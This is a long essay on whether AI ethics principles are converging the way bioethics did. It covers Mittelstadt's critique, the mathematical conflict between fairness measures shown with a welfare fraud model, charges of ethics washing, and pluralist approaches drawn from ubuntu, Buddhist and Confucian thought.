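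The Oviedo Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997, is a binding treaty on medicine and human rights. By November 2025, 31 countries had ratified it and six had signed without ratifying, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Nine of the Council's 46 members, including Germany, Britain, Austria and Belgium, had never signed. No country outside the Council had joined, although the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia were entitled to sign.

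Countries have stayed out of the treaty for different reasons. *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, from DRZE, Germany's reference centre for ethics in the life sciences, reports that German critics objected because the treaty allows some research on people who cannot consent. The treaty also bans creating embryos for research, according to the Council of Europe, whereas British law allows it under licence. Countries outside the treaty can still share its rules. Biopolitical Times' *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* notes that Germany and Britain, like the treaty, prohibit heritable genome editing through their own laws.

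Countries that join the treaty do not necessarily follow the same rule either. The treaty lets doctors take bone marrow from a child only for a brother or sister. Denmark, Croatia and Norway reserved the right to let a parent receive it, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* shows that France extended the exception to cousins, uncles, aunts, nephews and nieces. Türkiye's reservation is stricter than the treaty, because its law forbids taking such tissue from anyone who cannot consent. Denmark defended its exception partly by arguing that it serves the child's own interests, because the anaesthetic is the main risk and the child may lose a parent without the transplant.

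### The level at which bioethics converged

The best measure of agreement in research ethics is *What do international ethics guidelines say* (Bernabe, van Thiel and van Delden, 2016), which compares five major texts: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki, the Belmont Report, the Council of Europe's protocol on biomedical research and the guidelines of CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations. The paper extracted every instruction about what researchers ought to do, 560 in all, and merged duplicates to leave 386. Only about 32 of the 386 (8.2 per cent) had support in three or more of the five texts.

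That figure exaggerates the disagreement. The Nuremberg Code fits on a page, while the CIOMS guidelines come with long explanatory notes, so many instructions could appear in only one text. Many of these concern research that rich sponsors carry out in poor countries, which the Nuremberg judges had no reason to consider. Bernabe and colleagues attribute the result partly to differences in how specific the texts are and partly to real differences of concept and ideology.

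At least four of the five texts include instructions to minimise risk, make sure that the expected benefits justify it, use a sound scientific design and build on existing knowledge. Informed consent had the highest level of agreement of any topic. But only two of the five texts state beneficence or justice as a basic principle. Agreement was therefore stronger on some practical rules than on general principles, which is the reverse of what researchers have found in AI ethics.

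| Level | What most countries share | Where they still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Words | consent, benefit, harm, justice, dignity | very little |
| Meaning | what counts as informed consent, for the most part | dignity, the protection of human life |
| Rules | consent, prior review by a committee, minimised risk | placebos, embryo research, tissue from children |
| Decisions | clear abuses, cloned babies | therapeutic cloning and other hard cases |

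Bioethics therefore converged on shared language and a core of mostly procedural rules. Those rules have lasted partly because they leave hard decisions to local bodies. When several people asked the FDA to specify who should sit on an ethics committee, it declined because countries organise their committees differently. That flexibility makes it easier for countries to share a requirement for committee review. If AI ethics follows this precedent, governments might all require independent review of welfare fraud systems and still reach different verdicts on the same system.

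### How AI development differs from medicine

Mittelstadt doubts that AI ethics will converge even that far. In 2019 he identified four things that medicine has and AI development lacks, and some have since changed.

Mittelstadt is still right that AI differs from medicine in its aims and duties. A doctor and a patient broadly want the same thing, the patient's health, and the doctor has a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Nobody has that duty towards a welfare claimant whom a fraud model scores. The developer works for a company that answers to its shareholders, and the agency that buys the model may mainly want to save money. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. But the law under which they are incorporated lets shareholders sue to enforce that balance and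 gives no such right to people whom a model harms.

Common aims are less clearly necessary. In a drug trial, the researcher wants knowledge and the company paying for the trial wants a product. The Declaration of Helsinki accepts that the main purpose of medical research is to generate knowledge, but forbids researchers to put that purpose above participants' rights. Research ethics thus converged on its core rules although the parties wanted different things. Mittelstadt replies that medical institutions work under strict regulation, which protects patients and participants from commercial pressure. That is true, but it suggests that regulation can provide much of the protection that common aims provide in a doctor's surgery.

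Medicine also has centuries of professional norms, which doctors revised after their worst failures. AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never see the people their systems affect, so it is hard to tell who made a bad decision. The field has had serious scandals since 2019. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that took nationality into account, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. But the public directed its anger at ministers and officials, because there was no profession of AI developers to reform. Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, finds that AI ethics has only just begun the process that gave clinical ethics its standard training and textbooks. AI ethicists now have a professional association and occasional summer schools.

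Mittelstadt's third concern was that AI development lacked methods for translating principles into practice. Hospitals rarely decide cases by citing the four principles directly. They rely on institutional policies, precedents and committees shaped by those principles over decades. In 2019, developers had methods for considering values during design, but researchers had mostly tried these in universities. Developers now have many more options. The US standards institute NIST published a framework for managing AI risk in January 2023, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published that December, allows a company to have an auditor certify how it manages AI. Mittelstadt asked for methods proven to work. Certification is evidence that a company follows a procedure, but it does not by itself show that fewer honest claimants come under investigation.

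Accountability has changed the most. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise, and Mittelstadt thought comparable mechanisms for AI unlikely in the near term. Less than five years later, the EU's AI Act entered into force, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. A separate EU directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone whose only complaint was that a model had singled them out unfairly. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. Individual developers still do not need a licence in most countries.

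Mittelstadt allowed that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. European law has supplied much of this framework, but not the fiduciary duties.

### Codes of ethics in computing and business

Medicine may be an unusual field. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski describe business ethics, sports ethics and the ethics of the professions as branches of applied ethics that became established in the same decades as bioethics. Computing is the closest comparison for AI. Its two largest professional associations, the ACM and the IEEE, have published and revised codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt finds that these are short and theoretical and contain few specific norms. Either association can at most expel a member, who can still write software.

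McNamara and colleagues (2018) tested the ACM code on software engineers and students, and Hallamaa and Kalliokoski report that those who had read it made much the same decisions as those who had not. Studies of company codes outside computing have given similar results. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis in which a code on its own had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

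In the United States, a licensed engineer usually has to approve the plans for a public bridge and, like a doctor, can lose that licence for negligence. A programmer who writes software for a benefits agency faces nothing similar, and in this respect is more like a manager with a company code. Together with the evidence on codes, this contrast suggests, though it does not prove, that agreement affects practice when somebody enforces it. The Tuskegee study is consistent with this, since it continued until the press and Congress intervened, even though American doctors had two international texts to guide them.

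### What the comparison can still teach

Several writers accept much of this and still find the comparison useful. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, agree that guidelines are not enough to govern the AI industry. They want lawmakers to draw on bioethics so that ethical contributions take an explicit legal form. Mittelstadt's own proposals also borrow from medicine. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and building precedents from case studies of systems in use. On this reading, convergence depends on whether people build institutions and practices for AI like those that bioethics developed.

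Ratti argues that critics have mistaken the basis of the comparison. Beauchamp and Childress took their principles from what they call common morality, not from the nature of medicine. Beauchamp describes common morality as "applicable to all persons in all places". Developing an AI system is a human activity like any other, so the same principles apply to it whether or not programmers resemble doctors. If common morality exists, this is a good defence of using the four principles in AI. It doesn't support the forecast, though, because a morality that everyone already shares is not a sign of convergence.

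Hallamaa and Kalliokoski draw a more cautionary lesson. Bioethics succeeded as an institution, with about a hundred master's programmes and a requirement that medical researchers pass at least a nominal ethical review before beginning a study. Critics inside the field see drawbacks to this success. Bioethicists employed by hospitals, drug companies and for-profit review boards may suggest improvements to a system when they ought to be questioning it. The field also kept the priorities of the United States, where its central concepts took shape, and gave individual choice more attention than solidarity, public health or the common good. AI guidelines show a similar imbalance, since Jobin and colleagues found freedom and autonomy far more often than solidarity.

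The same two authors observe that bioethicists who start from different moral theories often recommend the same thing in practice, while those who share a theory often disagree about what to do. This favours the optimists. If it holds for AI, governments could agree on a rule without first settling their philosophical differences, just as the delegates who disagreed about dignity could all oppose cloning a child.

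### Whether explicability is a fifth principle

The medical comparison has also led to a dispute about what AI ethics adds to medical ethics. The dispute is about explicability, which Floridi and Cowls added to the four medical principles as the one that enables the other four.

In a well-known case, researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the hospital records only because doctors had sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to admit would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. The researchers noticed the error because asthma is an obvious danger, but they worried about similar errors that nobody would notice.

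Critics of the fifth principle say the original four already cover this case. Sending asthmatics home harms them, which violates non-maleficence. Patients who cannot learn why a hospital turned them away cannot make informed choices, which is a matter of autonomy, or appeal on fair terms, which is a matter of justice. Ratti thinks it is not difficult to reduce explainability to such a combination of more general principles. On this view, an explanation matters only for what it achieves, so explainability is a means to an end rather than a principle.

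Defenders accept that explicability serves the other principles but deny that this disqualifies it as a principle. Explicability would not qualify if principles had to be the most general moral standards, but Hallamaa and Kalliokoski describe the four principles themselves as mid-level norms, which bioethicists adopted so that they could make practical decisions without first settling on a moral theory. Defenders argue that explicability plays a similar role, because it connects a general concern for people's welfare and rights with a technical demand on the model.

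The critics also object that doctors cannot always explain their own judgments, so a new principle would either burden all of medicine or hold machines to a higher standard than people. Defenders reply that people can usually understand a doctor's decision from the doctor's training, professional norms and work setting, but have nothing comparable for understanding an opaque model's output.

Both sides would want the hospital to examine the pneumonia model before using it, so they disagree more about how to classify the requirement than about what to do. The classification matters more for the argument from precedent. Transparency, which includes explainability, was the most common principle in Jobin and colleagues' count. If the critics are right, AI ethics took its moral content from medicine and added a technical means of applying it, but if the defenders are right, the medical precedent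 had no separate place for the principle that AI organisations mention most often.

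## The view that the agreement is only in words

Sceptics accept that organisations keep choosing the same principles, but doubt that they want the same things. A company, a ministry and a trade union may all endorse fairness because each understands the word differently. Mittelstadt warned in 2019 against mistaking such a high-level compromise for a pre-existing consensus.

### Contested concepts

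The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept in the 1950s. He noticed that some disputes about the meaning of a word never end, even though the people in them are neither confused nor dishonest. His examples included art and democracy. Two people who disagree about whether a voting system is democratic usually both know the dictionary definition, but each has a different, reasonable account of what democracy requires, as part of a wider political outlook. Mittelstadt counts both fairness and dignity among these concepts.

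Suppose two officials at the welfare agency both sign a statement that AI must respect human dignity. One wants to scrap the fraud model because she thinks it degrading for a machine to sort claimants into suspects and non-suspects. The other wants to use it because he thinks it degrading for caseworkers to question people picked at random, and the model would spare most of them. The published guidelines would not settle their argument. Jobin and colleagues found that none of them defined dignity beyond saying that humans have it and robots do not, although some linked it to avoiding automated classification.

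Because of cases like this, Mittelstadt denies that consensus on a principle justifies the norms derived from it. The officials all support dignity but interpret it differently, so their agreement on the principle is not a reason to scrap the model or to use it.

Mittelstadt grants that ambiguity can be useful, because it lets people fit requirements to their setting. A hospital that allocates beds and an agency that looks for fraud probably shouldn't measure fairness in the same way, so different requirements in different settings are weak evidence of disagreement. It would be better evidence if people applied different requirements to the same system. Mittelstadt thinks conflicting requirements will almost certainly emerge, and that some of these conflicts will be true dilemmas that principlism cannot resolve.

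The vagueness extends beyond single principles. *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* covers 70 documents published between 2017 and 2020 and finds that they do not adequately define even the word "ethics". The boundaries between principles are also unclear. *Ethics by Configuration* sorted programmers' instructions under Australia's official AI principles and found that fairness, accountability and human-centred values overlapped, so it needed a rule for choosing among them.

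### What the documents mean by transparency

Jobin and colleagues also compared the passages on which they based their counts. They found that the documents differ in how they interpret each principle, why they consider it important, which issues and people they apply it to, and how they would put it into practice. The documents differ in all four ways on transparency.

| Question | Answers in different documents |
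|---|---|
| What should developers and users of AI disclose? | that they are using AI, the source code, how they use data, the evidence for the system, its limitations, who is responsible, how much they have invested, its possible impact |
| Why does it matter? | to reduce harm and improve AI, to meet legal requirements, to build trust, to support democracy |
| Where does it apply? | the use of data, contact between people and AI, automated decisions, the purpose of a system |
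| How should they achieve it? | audits, technical solutions, oversight, dialogue with the public, making whistleblowing easier |

Data protection offices and non-profit organisations are the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions come mostly from the private sector.

The reason for transparency can change what it requires. If the welfare agency wants to build trust, it might publish a short, reassuring leaflet explaining its fraud model. To reduce harm, it should give an outside auditor the model's error rates for each group of claimants, even if the results reduce public trust in the agency.

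Other principles vary in similar ways. The documents assign responsibility for AI's decisions to developers, designers, institutions or industry as a whole, and they disagree about whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Company documents tend to say AI should benefit the company's customers, whereas others name society, humanity or "all sentient creatures". Many documents call for more trust in AI, but one warns against trusting it too much.

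Some of these varied answers are compatible. If one document asks an agency to publish its source code, another to explain its decisions in plain language and a third to admit its model's limitations, the agency could do all three. Jobin and colleagues report the range of answers but not how often one document rules out what another demands, so their analysis cannot show how much of the divergence is conflict and how much is difference of emphasis.

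They do identify some real conflicts. One is between collecting larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias and giving people more control over their data to protect privacy. The welfare agency would face this conflict as soon as it tried to compare error rates by nationality, because it would have to record every claimant's nationality. Another is between avoiding all harm and weighing harms against benefits. A fraud model that makes any mistakes will send investigators to some honest people, which the first rule would prohibit but the second might allow.

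### Two readings of fairness

The conflict over fairness is unusual because arithmetic can show that it is unavoidable. Suppose the agency tests its model on two groups of 1,000 claimants, and fraud is twice as common in the first.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Frauds the model catches | 150 of 200 (75%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
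| Flags that prove right | 150 of 250 (60%) | 75 of 125 (60%) |
| Honest claimants flagged | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |

As with the two nationalities earlier, the model passes if fairness means equally reliable flags and fails if it means equal risk for honest claimants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that connects these quantities:

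$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

Here *p* is the rate of fraud in the group. *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of frauds the model misses, and *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of honest claimants it flags.

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of *N* claimants there are *pN* frauds, and the model catches *pN*(1 − *FNR*) of them. When 60 per cent of flags are right, the model flags two honest people for every three frauds it catches, and this ratio, 0.4 ÷ 0.6, is the formula's middle term. The false positive rate is the number of honest people flagged divided by the number of honest people in the group, (1 − *p*)*N*. It is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 12.5 per cent, for the first group and 0.111 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 5.6 per cent, for the second.

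Only the first term differs between the groups, and it depends entirely on how common fraud is. If the agency insists that flags be equally reliable and that the model catch the same share of fraud in both groups, the risk to honest people has to differ. It can equalise that risk only by giving up one of the other two:

- It can reduce the first group's risk to 5.6 per cent while keeping its flags 60 per cent reliable. The model would then flag about 44 honest people and 67 frauds in that group, so it would catch a third of the fraud there and three quarters in the second group.
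- It can raise the second group's risk to 12.5 per cent while still catching 75 of its 100 frauds. The model would then flag about 112 honest people in that group, and only 40 per cent of its flags would be right.

In practice, an agency would probably change the score at which it flags people in one group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which the outcome being predicted occurs in 50 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. With the same cut-off for both, the false positive rate is 26.7 per cent in the first group and 9.3 per cent in the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9 per cent and also brings the shares of missed cases close together. But by Chouldechova's formula, only about 54 per cent of the second group's flags would then be right, compared with 73 per cent in the first. The change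 makes the error rates nearly equal by wrongly flagging more people in the second group, without reducing wrongful flags in the first.

The same conflict lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica criticised it because its error rates differed between black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings. In those data 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates.

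Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three fairness conditions: a score means the same thing in each group, the average score of honest people is the same in each group, and so is that of dishonest people. All three can hold only if the groups have the same rate of dishonesty or prediction is perfect. The result also applies to human decision-makers, so the agency could not escape the problem by returning to caseworkers.

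A rule with some tolerance can occasionally satisfy both readings. Under the earlier limit of two percentage points, a model passed with equally reliable flags and false positive rates that differed by 1.3 points. The difference was this small because fraud was rare in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the three conditions can hold approximately only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. With fraud rates of 20 and 10 per cent, the gap in false positive rates is about seven points. The agency should also check where its fraud rates come from, since a group it has investigated more often will have more recorded fraud.

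The mathematics shows that the agency must choose between the readings, but not which is better. People who favour equal risk can point out, as Kleinberg and colleagues do, that honest members of the higher-scoring group have done nothing to deserve higher scores. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

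*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains one difficulty, which is that a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the agency begins scoring another 1,000 honest people in the first group, all pensioners whose claims are so simple that the model never flags them. The group's false positive rate falls from 100 in 800 to 100 in 1,800, or 5.6 per cent, the same as the second group's. The model now passes the test of equal risk, but the same 100 honest people still face investigation. The paper adds that making predictions worse for one group can also lower its rate, in which case a court detains people by chance rather than because they are the riskiest.

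Both readings have serious arguments behind them, as Gallie's idea requires, but a contested concept still has some agreed content. If only 30 per cent of flags were right in the first group, against 60 per cent in the second, and honest people in the first group were also more likely to be flagged, the model would fail on both readings. Governments that share the word "fairness" could probably agree to reject that system, so their agreement is not entirely verbal.

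### The charge that principles delay regulation

Sceptics who think the principles settle little need to explain why so many organisations publish them. Mittelstadt observes that developers give up nothing by signing a code without enforceable duties, and can improve their reputation immediately. Critics call this ethics washing, by analogy with the "greenwashing" of companies' environmental records.

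Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 major guidelines, asked whether they affect decisions in AI development, and answered "No, most often not." He argues that companies' guidelines suggest to legislators that the industry can govern itself and specific laws are unnecessary. He also noticed that the most frequent principles were those for which engineers had, or could develop, technical fixes. Privacy, fairness and accountability each appeared in about 80 per cent of the guidelines. Only three guidelines mentioned protecting whistleblowers, and only two hidden inputs such as energy and the labour of people who label data.

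Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, makes the broadest attack. He calls the principles meaningless because a company can define a word like "sustainability" to suit products it has already planned, and notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. He calls them isolated because developers' university courses and the industry they work in pay little attention to ethics. He calls them toothless because nobody enforces them. In 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects but gave it no power to stop any of them. Munn concludes that the principles are dangerous as well as useless, since they divert money and expertise from better work, such as auditing systems and consulting the communities that AI harms.

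The charge of delay was already common in 2019. AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* says that policymakers that year embraced AI ethics as a way to govern AI without stifling innovation, while critics attacked it as a ruse. It cites the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame, who thought that talk of "ethical AI" helped companies promote either no legal regulation or moderate regulation that mostly requires technical adjustments, and avoid restrictive regulation that limits or bans some uses. A law journal article, *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), made the same complaint about the European Commission's expert group, and its subtitle called the group's guidelines a "procrastination" of effective law enforcement.

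Later events count against the strongest version of this charge. Two years after those guidelines appeared, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which included outright bans, and the Act's preamble refers to the guidelines' seven principles. The guidelines did not prevent restrictive regulation in Europe and may have supplied some of its content. They could still have delayed it, but nobody can know how quickly the European Union would have acted without them. The European case also does not show what happened elsewhere.

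Recent evidence on companies is hard to interpret. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analysed what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of 424 articles on its website contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, the peak year, the articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. The article that used the word most was about a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included it. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text.

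Wilfley and colleagues conclude that this is significant ethics washing. Their counts do show that OpenAI talks much more about risk than about justice or the communities that AI affects. But ethics washing normally means using the language of ethics as a cover, and OpenAI hardly used that language. Safety is itself an ethical concern, which Jobin and colleagues counted under non-maleficence. Word counts also can't show whether the company's conduct matched its statements, a comparison the study leaves to future research.

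The claim that principles have changed little in practice also rests on less evidence than its frequent repetition suggests. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) says there is little evidence that the guidelines have meaningfully changed the design of AI systems, but its source is Mittelstadt's 2019 article, so this is not a separate finding.

### Replies to the sceptics

Ratti, writing in 2025, thinks Munn expects principles to function as rules. A rule settles a question, whereas people weigh principles against one another. He compares principles to the provisions of a constitution, which give general orientation and leave communities to work out specific standards. The Belmont Report's three principles served research ethics in this way, as common ground for people who disagreed about particular applications. On this account, critics are wrong to fault "fairness" for not telling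 a developer what to build, since a principle isn't meant to be that specific.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes ethical rules for AI systems that behave like people, treats Mittelstadt's objection as a reason to specify principles for particular settings rather than abandon them. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* does part of this work by compiling the more detailed requirements that existing documents place under each shared principle.

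A vague word can also help people find out where they disagree. ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about whether the same software was biased, so each had to say how it measured bias. Within a year, researchers had proved that the two measures conflict. A guideline could make such disclosure routine by requiring an agency to say which measure of fairness it has chosen, explain why, and publish the results for the alternatives. Claimants who prefer another measure would then know what to challenge.

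*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on AI agents for software engineers, argues that further specification of principles is not enough, because principles conflict with no indication of which takes precedence, and because relying on a list of them neglects traditions such as utilitarianism and the ethics of duty. It therefore calls for going beyond principlism. But utilitarians and defenders of duty also disagree with one another, and principlism was meant to let bioethicists set that dispute aside.

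Ratti's comparison with constitutions is a better reply to the charge that the principles are useless than to the doubt that they are converging. Countries with constitutions usually have courts that can choose between two readings of a clause and enforce their choice. No court has that authority over the world's AI principles. If each community works out its own standards, as Ratti recommends, the welfare agencies of two countries could still adopt opposite rules. He and Mittelstadt largely agree about what the shared principles leave undecided, but disagree about whether that is a defect.

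The problem has reappeared in the training of AI models. Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, uses a written list of principles to guide a model's training. Its developers tested a very general principle, doing what is good for humanity, and recognised that it left the interpretation to the AI system. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) borrows from legal theory and suggests supplementing the principles with human decisions about particular cases from varied settings and cultures. A model could then learn what people mean by a principle from how they apply it, much as lawyers learn from precedents. If people from different cultures decide the cases differently, the precedents will conflict, and the developers will have to decide which ones the model should follow.

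## The view that the world should keep several ethics of AI

Pluralists about AI ethics think developers should not use a single standard to settle every conflict they find among the moral judgments of different cultures. In their view, a single worldwide ethics of AI would be a loss even if governments could agree on one, because it would mostly be the ethics of the countries that build the technology. This is a claim about what ought to happen, so counting how many lists of AI principles match cannot refute it.

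### Whose priorities the lists express

The Observer Research Foundation noted that only a tenth of the 506 AI documents the Council of Europe had listed by October 2022 came from outside Europe and North America. Pluralists argue that this affects what the principles mean. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, give the example of justice, which the AI4People framework interprets to include righting past wrongs and sharing the benefits of AI. They object that the wealth still goes to a few countries that also profited unfairly from earlier industrial revolutions, while Congolese cobalt goes into the hardware and African data into the models. They want the principle to come with instructions for including the people who supply these resources.

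Other African scholars object to how organisations present the principles. *Whose responsibility?*, a 2026 review of their work, reports that guidelines often treat fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy as universal, although these values derive from Western liberal thought.

The stronger objection to a list of principles is that it leaves out some questions. For example, a team that checks the welfare fraud system for privacy and fairness has no particular reason to ask whether a district that supplied the data gets anything in return. The objection that the principles are Western is weaker, because a Western origin does not make a principle wrong for everyone else, and 193 countries have endorsed UNESCO's list.

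A principle can also do harm where people have good reasons to reject it. *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism* (Ess, 2020) describes a 1998 study of information systems for three Aboriginal peoples in Australia, the Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima. Western designers assumed that information should be equally open to all users. But these communities allow only certain people to hold certain knowledge, and they have rules against speaking the names of the dead. A searchable public archive would be highly transparent, but it would break these rules.

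### What ubuntu would change

Ubuntu is an ethical tradition from sub-Saharan Africa, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Mhlambi (2020) draws on it in *From Rationality to Relationality* to argue that automated decision systems do harm by violating people's relationships. Much Western philosophy holds that the capacity to reason makes someone a person. *Research summary* (Wright, 2020) explains that, for Mhlambi, personhood is a state that people maintain through how they treat their community, and that they can lose and regain. On this view, surveillance is harmful both because it invades privacy and because it treats each person as a set of data points, separate from everyone else.

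The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has worked out a more systematic version. *Towards a Human-Centred Approach to Data Extraction* (Ugar, 2024) applies it to companies that collect data. Metz thinks people should identify with each other, which means thinking of themselves as "we" and adjusting their goals so that others can reach theirs. They should also show solidarity, which means helping others for those others' sake. A welfare agency that studied poor families closely to help them, but never treated them as partners, would show solidarity with them without identifying with them, which Metz considers intrusive.

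Ugar uses this theory to criticise rules that rely on individual consent. Suppose the welfare agency wants claimants' phone records for its fraud model, and asks each claimant to tick a box. Many will not understand the terms, and organisations that collect data with consent often pass it on without asking again. Removing the names hides who the claimants are, but Ugar argues that the agency or a contractor can still treat their lives as a commodity. Another problem is that one claimant's records also describe everyone who called her.

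A rule based on ubuntu would put more of the burden on the organisation. Ugar wants companies to have duties of care, respect for dignity and beneficence towards the people whose data they take, since those people seldom control how it is taken. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a related approach to privacy, in which the ethical use of data depends on collective oversight rather than individual consent. Under such a rule, the agency might need approval from a body representing the affected communities before it could use any phone records, even if every claimant had consented.

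The principle of autonomy would also change, and Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) propose a relational version in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*. Gwagwa and colleagues cite a definition in which the community helps a person use her abilities and her knowledge of her circumstances to choose freely. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a paper on medicine in Africa, gives the example of an AI tool that correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends the treatment with the best evidence, but takes no account of her family obligations, her religion or whether she could keep to the treatment. A conventional rule on autonomy would require the doctor to inform her and let her decide. A relational rule would also cover whether the tool left room for her and the people close to her to talk and reach a decision together.

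Supporters of ubuntu have found weaknesses in this work. Afrika Techno Policy criticizes many papers for praising care and harmony without showing how ubuntu would change an institution or a decision, and finds little about procedure even in some of the best ones. African philosophers also disagree about the theory. Metz holds that a person's dignity does not depend on their conduct, whereas Ikuenobe, one of the critics Ugar discusses, thinks people partly earn it by respecting others. This difference could matter a good deal to a claimant who had committed fraud.

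Collective oversight can also protect a community at the expense of someone in it. Afrika Techno Policy reports that Mensah and van Wynsberghe take an African feminist position, criticise patriarchal interpretations of ubuntu, and want a version that deals with unequal power between men and women. For example, a claimant who has left a violent husband is safer under the individual rule if his relatives sit on the body that oversees her records.

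### Buddhist and Confucian approaches

Buddhist philosophy also challenges the usual Western defence of privacy, which assumes a separate self with a boundary that others should not cross. Buddhists regard that self as an illusion and a cause of suffering, so a right that protects it can look like a mistake. Ess nevertheless finds that people in Buddhist and Confucian societies protect something recognisable as privacy. In Thailand and China it has belonged mainly to the family or group, while in Germany and the United States it belongs mainly to the individual.

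These two versions would produce different rules for the fraud system. A rule on individual privacy would stop the agency from telling a husband what his wife had written on her claim. A rule on family privacy might allow that but forbid the agency to combine a whole household's records without the household's agreement. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom makes a similar distinction about consent to research. In Ess's summary, consent is more relational in a Buddhist setting and more individual in a Western one. Hongladarom also thinks a country's research ethics should develop from local sources and use their vocabulary, rather than translate a foreign code.

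Confucian ethics understands people through their roles, such as parent, child, official or subject, and the duties that come with them. People learn to perform these roles well through ritual, which includes everyday courtesies as well as ceremonies. Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher who writes on Confucianism and technology, emphasises ritual. A Confucian might object to an accurate fraud model, even one that claimants had consented to, because it replaces a meeting in which an official and a claimant have duties to each other. A Confucian rule might require a caseworker to speak with the claimant before opening an investigation. Unlike a rule on autonomy, which would protect the claimant's choice, this rule would protect her relationship with the official.

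Philosophical traditions show which other rules people could reasonably defend, but not what governments or citizens in Asia want. Finding out how many people would choose those rules takes surveys. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) warns that claims about Eastern and Western values often lack evidence. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for respect for privacy, freedom and autonomy, and that November China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing to protect personal data.

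### Three kinds of partial agreement

Few pluralists are relativists, who deny that any moral standard applies across cultures. Ess calls relativism self-contradictory when its supporters use it to demand tolerance from everyone, because tolerance then becomes a universal standard. Most pluralists look for a way to share part of an ethics and leave the rest to each culture, but they disagree about which part to share.

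Ess argues that cultures can share a norm and interpret it differently. He borrows the idea from Aristotle, who noticed that "healthy" has different meanings that all refer to health. An apple is healthy because it contributes to health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. In Ess's view, individual and family privacy are related in the same way.

Ess developed the idea partly through practical work. In 2000 the Association of Internet Researchers set up a committee of 20, including members from Japan, Malaysia and Thailand, to write ethical guidelines for studying people online. One question was when researchers could record behaviour in public places. Norway had much tighter restrictions than the United States, but the committee found that both countries justified their rules by what the people being recorded expected. It treated the two rules as different applications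 of one norm. Ess admits that no formula can distinguish applying a norm differently from abandoning it, so people have to rely on practical judgment, which can be wrong.

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same norms, each for their own reasons. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite Charles Taylor's example of human rights. Buddhists see human beings as much less special in the universe than most Western philosophers do, yet both can support the same rights. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied Rawls's idea to AI in 2020. He argued that people should look for fair principles that those with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it into AI systems. He considered an overlapping consensus on human rights as one source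 of such principles.

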